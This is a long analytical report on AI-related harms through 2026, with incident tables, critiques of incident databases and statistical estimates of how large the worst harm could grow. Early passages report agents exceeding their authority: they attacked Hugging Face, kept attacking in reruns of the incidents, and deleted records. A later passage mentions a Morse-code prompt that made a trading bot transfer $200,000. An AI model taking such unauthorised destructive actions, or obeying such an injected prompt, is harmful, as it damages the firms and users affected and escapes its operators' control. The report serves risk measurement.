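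Software can cause large losses without anyone intending harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the crashes cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. The update involved no AI agent, but an agent with similar access to as many machines could make an equally expensive mistake. Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988.

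The larger estimate assumes that agents would behave the same way towards more sensitive targets, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Obvious signs that a target was a working hospital might have a similar effect. But Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unmistakable. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own in the original incident, continued its attack in most reruns.

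Small losses in a handful of cases don't show that the average loss is small. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 accidental breaches cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average cost is then about $1.1 million, 11 times the usual cost, and the one expensive breach accounts for 91% of the total. Yet a sample of six breaches would include only $100,000 ones 99.4% of the time.

The evidence that agents have wide access is therefore strong, but the evidence that they would use it destructively is weaker. Opus 4.7's deletion of records and the deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere show that agents do take destructive steps without a hostile goal, but none of these agents is known to have knowingly endangered lives.

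### Evidence that would decide between them

The most direct evidence would come from giving agents the same task in sealed simulations of a software company, a hospital and a bank, then comparing how often they take destructive steps. If agents almost always stopped before taking such steps at the hospital and the bank, the small losses so far would be a better guide to the usual danger. If they took them as often as at the software company, the larger estimate would be more credible.

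Anthropic has run part of such an experiment by recreating the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. A better experiment would have to make the danger convincing without putting real people at risk.

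Researchers also need comparable rates from real use. Anthropic's first search found breaches in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while the UK institute found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12. The UK figure includes failed attempts, while Anthropic's counts only successful breaches. The tests also gave the agents different access, so neither rate can predict what would happen in an ordinary office. A useful count would cover all agents doing similar work and record what access they had, what they tried to do and whether anyone stopped them.

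Victims' accounts would help measure actual losses, including staff time and lost business. Independent searches of other developers' records could find breaches nobody has noticed. If many more incidents turned up and nearly all had cost little, that would support the smaller estimate. Even one very expensive case among them would show that the known incidents were misleading.

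## Has the worst harm grown since 2010?

As of early December 2026, the deadliest known harm with an established link to an automated system was still the two 737 MAX crashes, which had killed 346 people by March 2019. The largest lasting financial loss from a single software malfunction was at Knight Capital in 2012, although Boeing paid more to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. The worst harm has grown steeply only for general-purpose models, from one alleged death in 2023 to at least 156 deaths in the missile strike on the school in Minab, but nobody has yet established that a model contributed to any of these deaths.

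### The cases side by side

Sums of money in the table from before 2025 are adjusted to 2025 US dollars with the US consumer price index, while those from 2025 and 2026 are unadjusted. "Total" marks a cumulative harm. The figures cover the whole harm, regardless of how much the AI system contributed to it.

| Year | Case | Deaths | Money | People affected | System | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
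| 2010 | Flash crash | None known | $1.5 trillion, mostly reversed | Unknown | Rule-based | Contributory |
| 2012 | Knight Capital | None known | $650 million | One firm | Rule-based | Direct |
| 2013–2019 | Dutch childcare benefits (total) | Unknown | Unknown | 26,000 to over 40,000 parents | Learned | Contributory |
| 2015–2019 | Robodebt (total) | Unknown | $1.7 billion in false debts | 433,000 to over 500,000 | Rule-based | Direct |
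| 2017 | Killings of Rohingya in Myanmar (total) | About 10,000 | Unknown | 725,000 refugees | Learned | Alleged |
| 2017–2019 | Detention in Xinjiang (total) | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 1 million in camps | Mostly rule-based | Contributory |
| 2018 | Uber test car in Tempe | 1 | Unknown | 1 | Learned | Contributory |
| 2018–2019 | Two 737 MAX crashes | 346 | $3 billion paid by Boeing | 346 | Rule-based | At least contributory |
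| To 2023 | Misuse of Tesla's Autopilot (total) | 14 | Unknown | At least 14 | Learned | Contributory |
| 2020 | Cloned-voice theft (UAE inquiry) | None known | $44 million | One company | Learned | Alleged |
| 2021 | Zillow Offers (total) | None known | $650–680 million | One firm | Learned | Contributory |
| From 2023 | Lavender, Gaza (total) | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 37,000 marked as militants | Learned | Alleged |
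| 2023–2026 | Deaths linked to chatbots, including Tumbler Ridge (total) | 22 | Unknown | At least 22 | General-purpose | Alleged |
| 2024 | Arup | None known | $26 million | One firm | Learned | Contributory |
| 2025 | Xiaomi crash in Anhui | 3 | Unknown | 3 | Learned | Alleged |
| 2025 | AI-related crime reported to the FBI (total) | Not counted | $893 million | 22,364 complaints | Mixed | Alleged |
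| 2025–2026 | Grok's sexualised images (total) | None known | Unknown | Unknown, from up to 3 million images | General-purpose | Direct |
| 2026 | Tumbler Ridge shooting | 8 | Unknown | At least 8 | General-purpose | Alleged |
| 2026 | School in Minab | 156 to 175 | Unknown | At least 156 | Learned, with a general-purpose model | Alleged |
| 2026 | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | None known | Unpublished | One firm and some customers | General-purpose | Direct |

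This list leaves out NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 because, unlike the 737 MAX's MCAS software, neither took over a judgement that a person would otherwise make. NotPetya did over $13 billion of damage in 2025 dollars, and the CrowdStrike update cost the largest US companies about $5.5 billion. A literal reading of "any automated system" would include both, and NotPetya would then hold the record for lasting losses from 2017 onwards, but the record would become a list of computer failures in general.

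### Deaths under three rules

The running maximum for deaths depends on which systems count and on whether an allegation is enough. These are the largest tolls from a single event:

| Systems counted | Established links only | Alleged links included |
|---|---|---|
| All automated systems | 1 from March 2018, 189 from October 2018 | The same |
| Learned systems and general-purpose models | 1 from March 2018, 2 by August 2023 | Also 3 from March 2025, 8 from 10 February 2026, at least 156 from 28 February 2026 |
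| General-purpose models only | None | 1 from 2023, 2 from April 2025, 8 from 10 February 2026, at least 156 from 28 February 2026 |

If all automated systems count, the highest death toll from a single event rises sharply with the Lion Air crash and then does not change for eight years. Counting the two 737 MAX crashes as one event raises the maximum to 346, but it still does not increase afterwards. Published death counts for Minab are close to the Lion Air toll but do not exceed it.

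The highest confirmed death toll from a single event involving a learned system has hardly grown. Uber's test car killed one person in 2018. The 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to misuse of Autopilot killed 14 people, so one of those crashes must have killed two. If the Pentagon's unpublished report confirms that reliance on the Maven system contributed to the Minab strike, the maximum will rise from two to at least 156.

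The worst recorded harm from general-purpose models has risen steeply, but all the cases behind that rise are allegations. Some of the rise was also unavoidable, because few people used such models before late 2022 and the first death blamed on one was bound to become the worst harm on record for them.

For learned systems, the answer depends on whether Myanmar is included. If a whole campaign of killing counts as one harm and an alleged link is enough, the worst harm peaked at about 10,000 deaths in 2017, and nothing since has come near it. Including Myanmar therefore rules out a rising trend, but it requires accepting a link that no study has measured.

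### Money under three rules

The largest financial harm depends on whether we count falls in prices, losses, debts or legal payments. If temporary falls in share prices counted, the largest would be the 2010 flash crash, at about $1.5 trillion, and no later case would come close. The crash's lasting cost to people who sold at low prices is unknown.

Knight Capital lost $650 million, the largest known lasting loss from a single malfunction. Boeing's settlement is worth about $3 billion in 2025 dollars, but the company paid it to resolve a charge of deceiving a regulator, so it is a poor measure of what the crashes cost. Whether or not the settlement counts, the largest loss from a single event involving any automated system has not grown since 2019.

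Robodebt caused the most cumulative harm of the government schemes. Its false debts totaled about $1.7 billion at the average exchange rate of those years. The government collected less than half of that, roughly $700 million, which is close to Knight's loss.

Zillow's 2021 loss was about a fifth larger than Knight's 2012 loss in the dollars of the time, but the two are within about 5% of each other after adjusting for inflation. Zillow's loss also built up over time, while Knight's came from a single event.

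The largest single theft established to have involved a learned system is Arup's $26 million loss in 2024. If the allegation in the 2020 case were enough, the largest would be that $44 million theft, and the maximum would not have risen since, even though voice and video imitation became much better and cheaper. If court awards counted, the largest sum for a single event would be the $243 million that the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay over one fatal crash, which Tesla has appealed. The FBI's $893 million figure is larger, but it is a cumulative total.

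Almost no harms involving general-purpose models have a published dollar figure. Nobody has published the losses from the attack on Hugging Face or from the theft that hit thousands of a software vendor's customers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a list by the AI Incident Database's editor, includes one of the few incidents with a dollar figure. In May 2026 a user of X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that made a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. That small figure reflects missing data more than small harms. If investigators found that the thieves who took $6 billion from Binance had relied on a general-purpose model, the largest recorded loss for these models would rise 30,000-fold.

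### More incidents, most of them small

The number of recorded incidents has grown much faster than the harm done by the worst ones. The AI Incident Database counted 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to figures Williams and Scurrell take from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022, according to the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The count grew 2.4 times from 2023 to 2025, while none of the established maximums for deaths rose after August 2023.

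The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, also shows a sharp increase. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Reporters now write far more about AI, so some of the extra incidents may be ones that nobody would have covered five years ago.

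Much of the growth in reported incidents comes from fraud and fakery. Tools that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Typical entries in Atherton's list are a $13,000 extortion in Washington state with a cloned voice and a $14,000 cryptocurrency scam in Ontario with a fake video of a YouTube star. Matching Knight's loss would take about 50,000 thefts of $13,000, so hundreds of new entries like these can double the count without changing the size of the largest harm.

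There is some evidence that harms larger than the small frauds but smaller than the record cases have become more common. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The AI Index's count of incidents rose by 56% over the same period, so serious incidents may have become a larger share of the total. However, a single deepfake scam can count as lost money, invaded privacy and malicious content, so the near-doubling could partly reflect the spread of the same kind of fraud.

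### Ten incidents with the highest rating

The tracker's severity ratings seem more alarming. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1 (negligible) and ten had a rating of 5 (catastrophic).

If the tracker uses the same thresholds as MIT's expert survey, a 5 means a loss of at least $100 billion, about 150 times Knight's loss. Even NotPetya would fall far short of that threshold. Ten losses of that size would total at least $1 trillion.

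Giudici and colleagues do not name the ten incidents. Among the cases in the table, only the flash crash involved a sum that large, and it was a temporary fall in market value. Ten separate losses of $100 billion would be very hard to overlook, so most of these ratings probably do not represent actual losses. The language model that assigns them may have counted a fall in a company's share price, or a warning about future losses, as actual damage. The tracker's monetary thresholds may also differ from the survey's. The ten ratings can't serve as evidence that AI has caused a financial catastrophe until someone checks each incident.

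Ordinary rating errors could also produce ten 5s. When Mylius introduced the ratings in 2025, spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. For direct financial harm, 322 incidents have a rating other than 1 or 5. If a fifth of those ratings are wrong, there are about 64 errors, and only ten would need to have landed on 5. Mylius found fewer disagreements in categories that depend on numbers, so the error rate for financial harm may be lower, but even a 5% rate would mean about 16 errors.

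Rating errors don't cancel out at the top of a scale, because many more incidents belong just below the top than at it. Suppose 100 incidents should be rated 4 and one should be rated 5, and the model rates a tenth of incidents one level too high and a tenth one level too low. About ten of the 4s would become 5s and the one real 5 would probably keep its rating, so the tracker would show about 11 catastrophes instead of one.

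The rating is reasonable in the one large case that is easy to check. In an extract of the data in Giudici and colleagues' paper, the 737 MAX entry has a 4 for direct physical harm, which is right for either 189 or 346 deaths. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also says that the model now agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article supporting that claim has not appeared yet, and the Initiative says on another page that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

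Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity levels, and environmental harm came out highest. They caution that a high value does not mean greater severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, and a category in which nearly every incident sits at the same level will always look extremely uneven on this measure.

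### What the databases miss

Most organisations have no legal duty to report an AI incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, reviewed the rules as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to combine the reports or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, and New York's will be similarly narrow when it takes effect in 2027. Williams and Scurrell argue that high reporting thresholds and companies' commercial interests make the published counts severe underestimates.

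The databases therefore depend on volunteers and the press. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. Atherton tested this by searching the local press in Kosovo, working backwards from reports of fake election videos. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 came from that small country. Similar searches elsewhere would probably find many more incidents, so the number of entries from a country partly depends on how thoroughly an editor has searched.

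These gaps distort the count more than the maximum, because journalists will not overlook an airliner crash with 189 people on board, wherever it happens. But they can easily fail to learn that an automated system contributed to a well-known disaster. If the true maximum is higher than the recorded one, a hidden cause of this kind is the most likely reason.

War is the clearest example. The Israeli officers' figures imply that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people as militants. If strikes killed a tenth of them, that would be 370 deaths, more than the 737 MAX toll, without counting relatives or neighbours. The highest death toll from a learned system may therefore already be far above two, and the evidence that could settle it is in military files. Companies also have reasons to stay quiet about thefts, so a loss larger than Arup's could remain secret for years.

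Other harms come to light through lawsuits and late reporting. Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI about eight months after her death. Entries added to the database in mid-2026 include a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland and a 2023 stroke during sinus surgery, in which a navigation system with AI features allegedly gave faulty guidance. Williams and Scurrell also cite the allegation that an American insurer used predictive algorithms to deny care to elderly patients, though nobody has established the size of that harm. The most recent year in any chart is therefore the least complete, and a maximum that looks level today may have to be revised.

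One late entry concerns the February 2023 earthquake that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, far more than any plane crash. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. If better warnings had prevented even 1% of the deaths, they would have saved over 500 people. However, the but-for test counts against including the case, because without the alert system those people would not have received its warnings either. The case belongs in the record only if failing to prevent a harm counts as helping to cause it. That is also the main issue in the claim that OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

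### Entries that are not events

A count of database entries can greatly overstate or understate the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries rose almost tenfold while separate cases rose threefold, and there were too few cases to support any trend.

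The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem. The same researchers found 12 matching entries for 2025, which referred to between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one on chatbot characters designed to promote various harms.

Related entries also aren't always duplicates. The Minab strike has two entries, one for the strike itself and one for Gemini and Grok wrongly identifying a real photograph of the victims' graves as an image of another disaster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April describes a similar case, in which a coding agent allegedly published an attack on a volunteer programmer. A news article about the attack contained invented quotations, apparently written by AI, and received its own entry.

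Splitting an event raises the count but can never raise the maximum, and it can lower it, as with the two 737 MAX crashes.

### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs nationwide for four to five hours. It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001 (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026). By 9 p.m. airlines had delayed more than 8,000 flights and cancelled 7,000 (Rose, Kim and Chappell, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026).

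Many people blamed AI. The FAA had recently begun to introduce SMART, an AI tool that advises air traffic controllers, and had published a fact sheet about it three days earlier. Nobody produced evidence of a connection beyond this timing. The FAA ruled out SMART the same evening, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), and the tool's supplier also denied any part in the failure.

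The FAA and the supplier both had an interest in clearing the tool of blame, and the first official explanation was incomplete. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old, overloaded switches, routers and copper lines, but could not say why they had become overloaded on an ordinary day. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) were more specific, saying that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage. That would explain the timing without AI being involved.

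*AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (Greenwood, 2026) noted that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was still blaming AI four days later, despite these explanations. Greenwood thinks AI is unlikely to have played a direct role, but suggests that organisations are rushing security updates because they fear AI hackers, and that this leads to mistakes. If that happened here, the ground stop would count as an AI incident under a very generous reading of "indirectly", even though no AI system did anything.

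A false entry of this size would badly distort the record. If each of the 15,000 delayed or cancelled flights carried 100 people, the stoppage affected 1.5 million people, more than any single event in the table and more than the number held in Xinjiang's camps. Wrongly blaming such a large event on AI sets a new maximum that stays in place until someone corrects the entry, while missing a scam only lowers the yearly count by one and leaves the maximum unchanged.

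False attributions can also make the worst harm on record appear to grow, even if AI systems have become no more dangerous. When a computer failure grounded flights across the United States in January 2023, people feared a cyberattack, but the FAA later found that contract workers had accidentally deleted files. After a similar failure in 2026, people suspected AI. The public may now blame AI for breakdowns that it would once have blamed on hackers or old equipment.

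## How large a record would chance and wider use produce on their own?

Even if AI systems were no more dangerous in 2026 than in 2010, the worst harm on record would very probably have grown over that period. With no underlying trend, about 3.4 of the 17 years would set a new record on average, counting the first. Wider use raises the maximum further, because each additional event could be a very large one. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. If the actual number of events grew as much, the largest event in a typical year would become 1.6 to 3.6 times as large, depending on how common very large events are compared with small ones.

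### Record years in a series with no trend

Suppose each year's worst harm is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The first year sets a record automatically. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, because either year is equally likely to be the worse. In general, year n has a 1 in n chance of being the worst so far, so the expected number of record years is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

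For the 17 years from 2010 to 2026, the formula gives an average of 3.44 records. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives the formula and describes how slowly this average grows. The average takes 83 years to reach five. The formula works for deaths, money or any other unit because it depends only on which year was worse, not by how much.

The number of record years in a real series varies around the average. Krug's *Records in a changing world* gives a formula for the variance, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 over 17 years. Anything from two to five record years would therefore be unremarkable.

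Counting only established links, the record for deaths across all automated systems has risen once, in 2018. The first year of a series is always a record, so 2010 and 2018 make two record years. A series with no trend would produce two or fewer about 26% of the time. This comparison is approximate because the formula doesn't account for ties, and several early years tie at zero known deaths.

The eight years since 2018 without a new record are also unsurprising. By chance alone, the largest of 17 yearly values is equally likely to fall in any year, so the probability that it falls in the first nine is 9/17, or 53%. Knight Capital's 2012 loss is still the largest from a single malfunction, and the probability that the largest value falls in the first three years is 3/17, or 18%. Neither gap is good evidence that automated systems have become safer.

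For general-purpose models, including alleged links, the maximum rose in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Three or more record years out of four would happen by chance 29% of the time, so the number of records is unsurprising. But the formula does not account for their size, and the death toll in this category rose from one to at least 156.

### More events each year

The 1-in-n rule assumes the same number of events every year. Krug shows that when the number changes, the chance of a new record equals the newest year's share of all events so far. The AI Incident Database counted 744 incidents from 2023 to 2025, 362 of them in 2025. If every incident had the same chance of being the worst, 2025 had a 49% chance of setting the record for those three years, compared with 33% if each year had had the same number of incidents.

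Steady growth also stops the chance of a new record from falling over time. If the number of incidents keeps growing by 56% a year, the average rate between 2023 and 2025, each new year has about a 36% chance of setting a record, however long the series runs. If the number stayed the same each year, the chance would fall to 6% by the seventeenth year.

The same calculation can sometimes show that growth isn't the whole explanation. Krug describes Yang's model of why Olympic records are broken so often. Yang estimated that the population of potential athletes grew by about 8% between Games. That growth alone would produce a record in only about 7% of contests. Athletes broke records much more often, so something besides the number of potential athletes must have changed. A similar test for AI would need many separate series of records and a reliable count of events.

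### The Pareto tail

To work out how much a maximum should grow, and not just how often, one needs a rule for the sizes of large events. The usual choice is the Pareto tail, also called a power law:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here X is the size of an event, m is the smallest size to which the rule applies, and a is the tail exponent. The tail is heavier when a is smaller. An event ten times larger is 100 times rarer if a = 2, ten times rarer if a = 1, and five times rarer if a = 0.7. When a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the observed events tends to keep rising as more of them occur.

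Among n events, the expected number larger than x is n(m/x)^a. The typical maximum is roughly the size at which this number equals one. Solving for x gives:

x = m × n^(1/a)

The maximum therefore grows as n^(1/a). The next table applies this to the incident counts. The middle column compares the largest event of 2025 with the largest of 2023, given that 2025 had 2.4 times as many incidents. The last column tracks the largest event since the start of 2023, which by the end of 2025 is the maximum of all 744 incidents.

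| Tail exponent a | Growth in the year's maximum | Growth in the running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 2.4 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.7 | 3.6 times | 9.9 times |

Any single maximum can be much larger or smaller than the typical one. If a = 1, the largest event has a 90% chance of being between a third of the typical maximum and 20 times it. If a = 0.7, the range widens to between a fifth and 70 times the typical maximum. A tenfold jump from one year to the next could therefore be due to chance alone.

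The rise from one death to 156 is harder to attribute to chance, but a heavy tail could still produce it. With a = 0.7, the typical maximum would grow that much if the number of events grew 34-fold. However, a suicide after months of conversation and a missile strike on a school have little in common, so a single Pareto tail probably does not describe both.

### Reported incidents and actual events

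Here n should be the number of events that actually happened, and reported incidents are a poor measure of that. If reports rose from 2023 to 2025 only because editors searched harder, n did not grow and neither should the maximum. Mengesha and colleagues consider the counts a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, but a lower bound for each year doesn't show how fast the number of events grew.

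Exposure can also be measured by usage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined several public sources into an index of incidents and an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by a factor of about 4.5 each year. Over the two years, incidents grew about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. If a = 1, the typical yearly maximum would have grown about fourfold with incidents as n, but about twentyfold with usage as n, which assumes that each use kept the same chance of causing harm. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

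Trout and colleagues also see signs that the worst losses per incident are growing. They compare a 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company claimed that false statements in Google's AI search had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They attribute the increase to AI being used for more important work. That may be right, but a fourfold growth in incidents would also make the largest loss bigger, even if each incident were no more likely to cause a severe loss. Separating the two explanations would require comparing all the losses from each year, including the small ones. The report's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

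### Wars, nuclear accidents and data breaches

Older fields have enough large events for researchers to estimate a. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found that a Pareto tail plausibly describes battle deaths in wars between states. Clauset's exponent of 1.53 is for the probability density. That exponent is one more than a, so a is about 0.53. He estimates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century.

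Clauset also tested whether the decades since 1940 have been unusually peaceful. Five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. But 62% of simulated histories with no change in the underlying process contained a stretch at least as peaceful. The pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to stand out clearly from chance. Eight years without a deadlier AI-involved event is therefore very little evidence that the underlying risk has changed.

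Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record that includes civil wars and reached a similar exponent, about 0.67. Conflicts with over 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so they argue that 60 years without one is little evidence of whether the danger has fallen. They also point out that no war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll is finite. Their estimate of it is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the record contains too few of the largest possible wars.

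*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 nuclear power accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total. Accidents per reactor became rarer after the 1970s, and the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with a tail exponent (*a*) of about 0.55. Someone who looked only at the typical accident would have concluded that the industry's risk had fallen, and would have missed that a growing share of it came from a few extreme accidents.

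The closest of these fields to AI is computer security. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied thefts and losses of personal records. The number of events rose very rapidly until mid-2006, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed, with the tail exponent *a* at about 0.7. Total losses can then grow faster than the number of events, because a larger set of events is more likely to include extreme ones. The internet would therefore seem more and more dangerous even if each breach were no more likely to be huge than before.

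That stability did not last. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) found that a had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. It also estimated that no breach at the time could exceed about 200 million records, and that this limit would grow by half within five years. The estimated maximum fitted the data well, but the true maximum was at least 15 times larger, because Yahoo had already lost data on 3 billion accounts in a 2013 breach it had not yet disclosed.

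Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims to identify cyber events that hit more than one organisation. They estimate a at about 0.74, using the number of victims in place of financial losses. They calculate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, with losses of perhaps $200 billion, should occur about once in 206 years. That figure is little more than a guess, because its standard deviation is 621 years.

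| Record | Data | Exponent a | Growth in the typical maximum if events rise 2.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | 51 deadliest of 95 wars, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | 5.3 times |
| Armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | 331 deadliest of 565, AD 1–2015 | 0.67 | 3.8 times |
| Nuclear accidents (Wheatley and colleagues) | 59 costing over $20 million, after 1980 | 0.55 | 5.0 times |
| Lost personal records (Maillart and Sornette) | Largest of 956 events, 2000–2008 | 0.7 | 3.6 times |
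| Large data breaches (Wheatley and colleagues) | 619 breaches, 2007–2015 | 0.57, falling to 0.37 | 4.7 to 11 times, up to the limit |
| Multi-victim cyber events (Henderson and colleagues) | Over 150 events, 2020–2024 | 0.74 | 3.3 times |

All six estimates of a are below 1. If harm involving AI has a similar tail, wider use alone would make the largest harm grow faster than the number of events.

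### The missing estimate for AI

Nobody appears to have published a Pareto fit to the sizes of actual AI harms. *RiskNet* (2026) reports an exponent of about 2.53 for 54,386 AI incidents, but it measures an incident's size by the number of news reports about it, and a lawsuit involving a celebrity can attract more coverage than a fatal crash.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 language models. For 13 of them, the best fit was a stretched exponential, a curve that eventually falls faster than a power law. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models. But the severity scale has only eight levels above zero, so it can't show how extreme events behave. The paper also graded wrong answers, which may never have hurt anyone.

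Data on real incidents have similar problems. Giudici and colleagues treat the MIT tracker's severity ratings as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount, but fitting a Pareto distribution requires measured amounts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that 96% of autonomous vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025 were negligible or minor. Only three were "substantial", which is far too few to estimate the tail of the distribution.

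Insurers and risk analysts therefore use data from other fields. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) proposes using cloud outages and faulty software updates as analogues, because AI catastrophes have been too rare to provide loss data. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the known failures of a similar non-AI system and adds a small probability of an extreme failure. That probability is the most important number in the model, and experts choose it by judgement.

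### Why a few large events leave the exponent uncertain

The standard estimate of a uses only the k events larger than m. It equals k divided by the sum of ln(x/m) over those events, where x is the size of each event. Its standard error is about a/√k. For the 51 wars in Clauset's tail, this gives 0.53/√51, or about 0.07, which matches the error he reports.

With ten events and an estimated tail exponent of 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.22, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 1.13. Across that interval, if the number of events rose 2.4 times, the typical maximum could grow by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 27. The list of deadly single events with an established link to an automated system has about ten entries, most of them car crashes with one or two deaths.

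More data may not show the shape of the tail either. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which looks much like a Pareto tail over a limited range but makes the largest events much rarer. Both distributions can fit every event seen so far while giving very different probabilities for an event 100 times larger.

### The rule of three

A different calculation applies when an event has never happened. Suppose it has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

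(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

No single event with an established link to an automated system has killed 1,000 people since 2010. If each of the 17 years counts as one trial, the upper bound on the annual chance of such an event is about 18% by the rule of three, or 16% by the exact formula. The record is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one such event about every six years. General-purpose models have been in wide use only since late 2022, or about four years. That is too few trials for the rule to be accurate, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year.

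Stating the upper bound per incident makes it look more reassuring than it is, because the unit is so small. None of the 744 incidents from 2023 to 2025 has an established link to 1,000 deaths, so the upper bound is 3/744, or 0.4% per incident. At that rate, the next 744 incidents would still include three such events on average. Those incidents would take little more than a year to accumulate at the recent rate of growth, and less if use spread faster.

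### What the methods assume

The rule of three and the Pareto calculation for total events both assume that events are independent. AI incidents may not be, because many systems share the same model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could cause thousands of failures at once. Those failures would be a single large event, and thousands of earlier safe uses would be weak evidence of how likely it was.

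The Pareto calculation also assumes that the largest events follow the same rule as the smaller ones. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that the largest nuclear accidents were too big even for a Pareto tail fitted to the rest. It calls such outliers "dragon kings" and suggests that a different mechanism may take over once an accident gets out of control. The calculation could also overestimate the largest events because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, people respond to a disaster while it unfolds. As NotPetya spread in 2017, companies it had not reached switched off their computers, which limited the damage.

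Above all, these methods assume that the process producing the harm stays the same. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which models losses from AI catastrophes, assumes this about their frequency. The nuclear and data-breach records show that tails can change within a decade or so, and AI systems are changing faster than reactors did. Trout and colleagues argue that this will cause insurers' models to lag behind.

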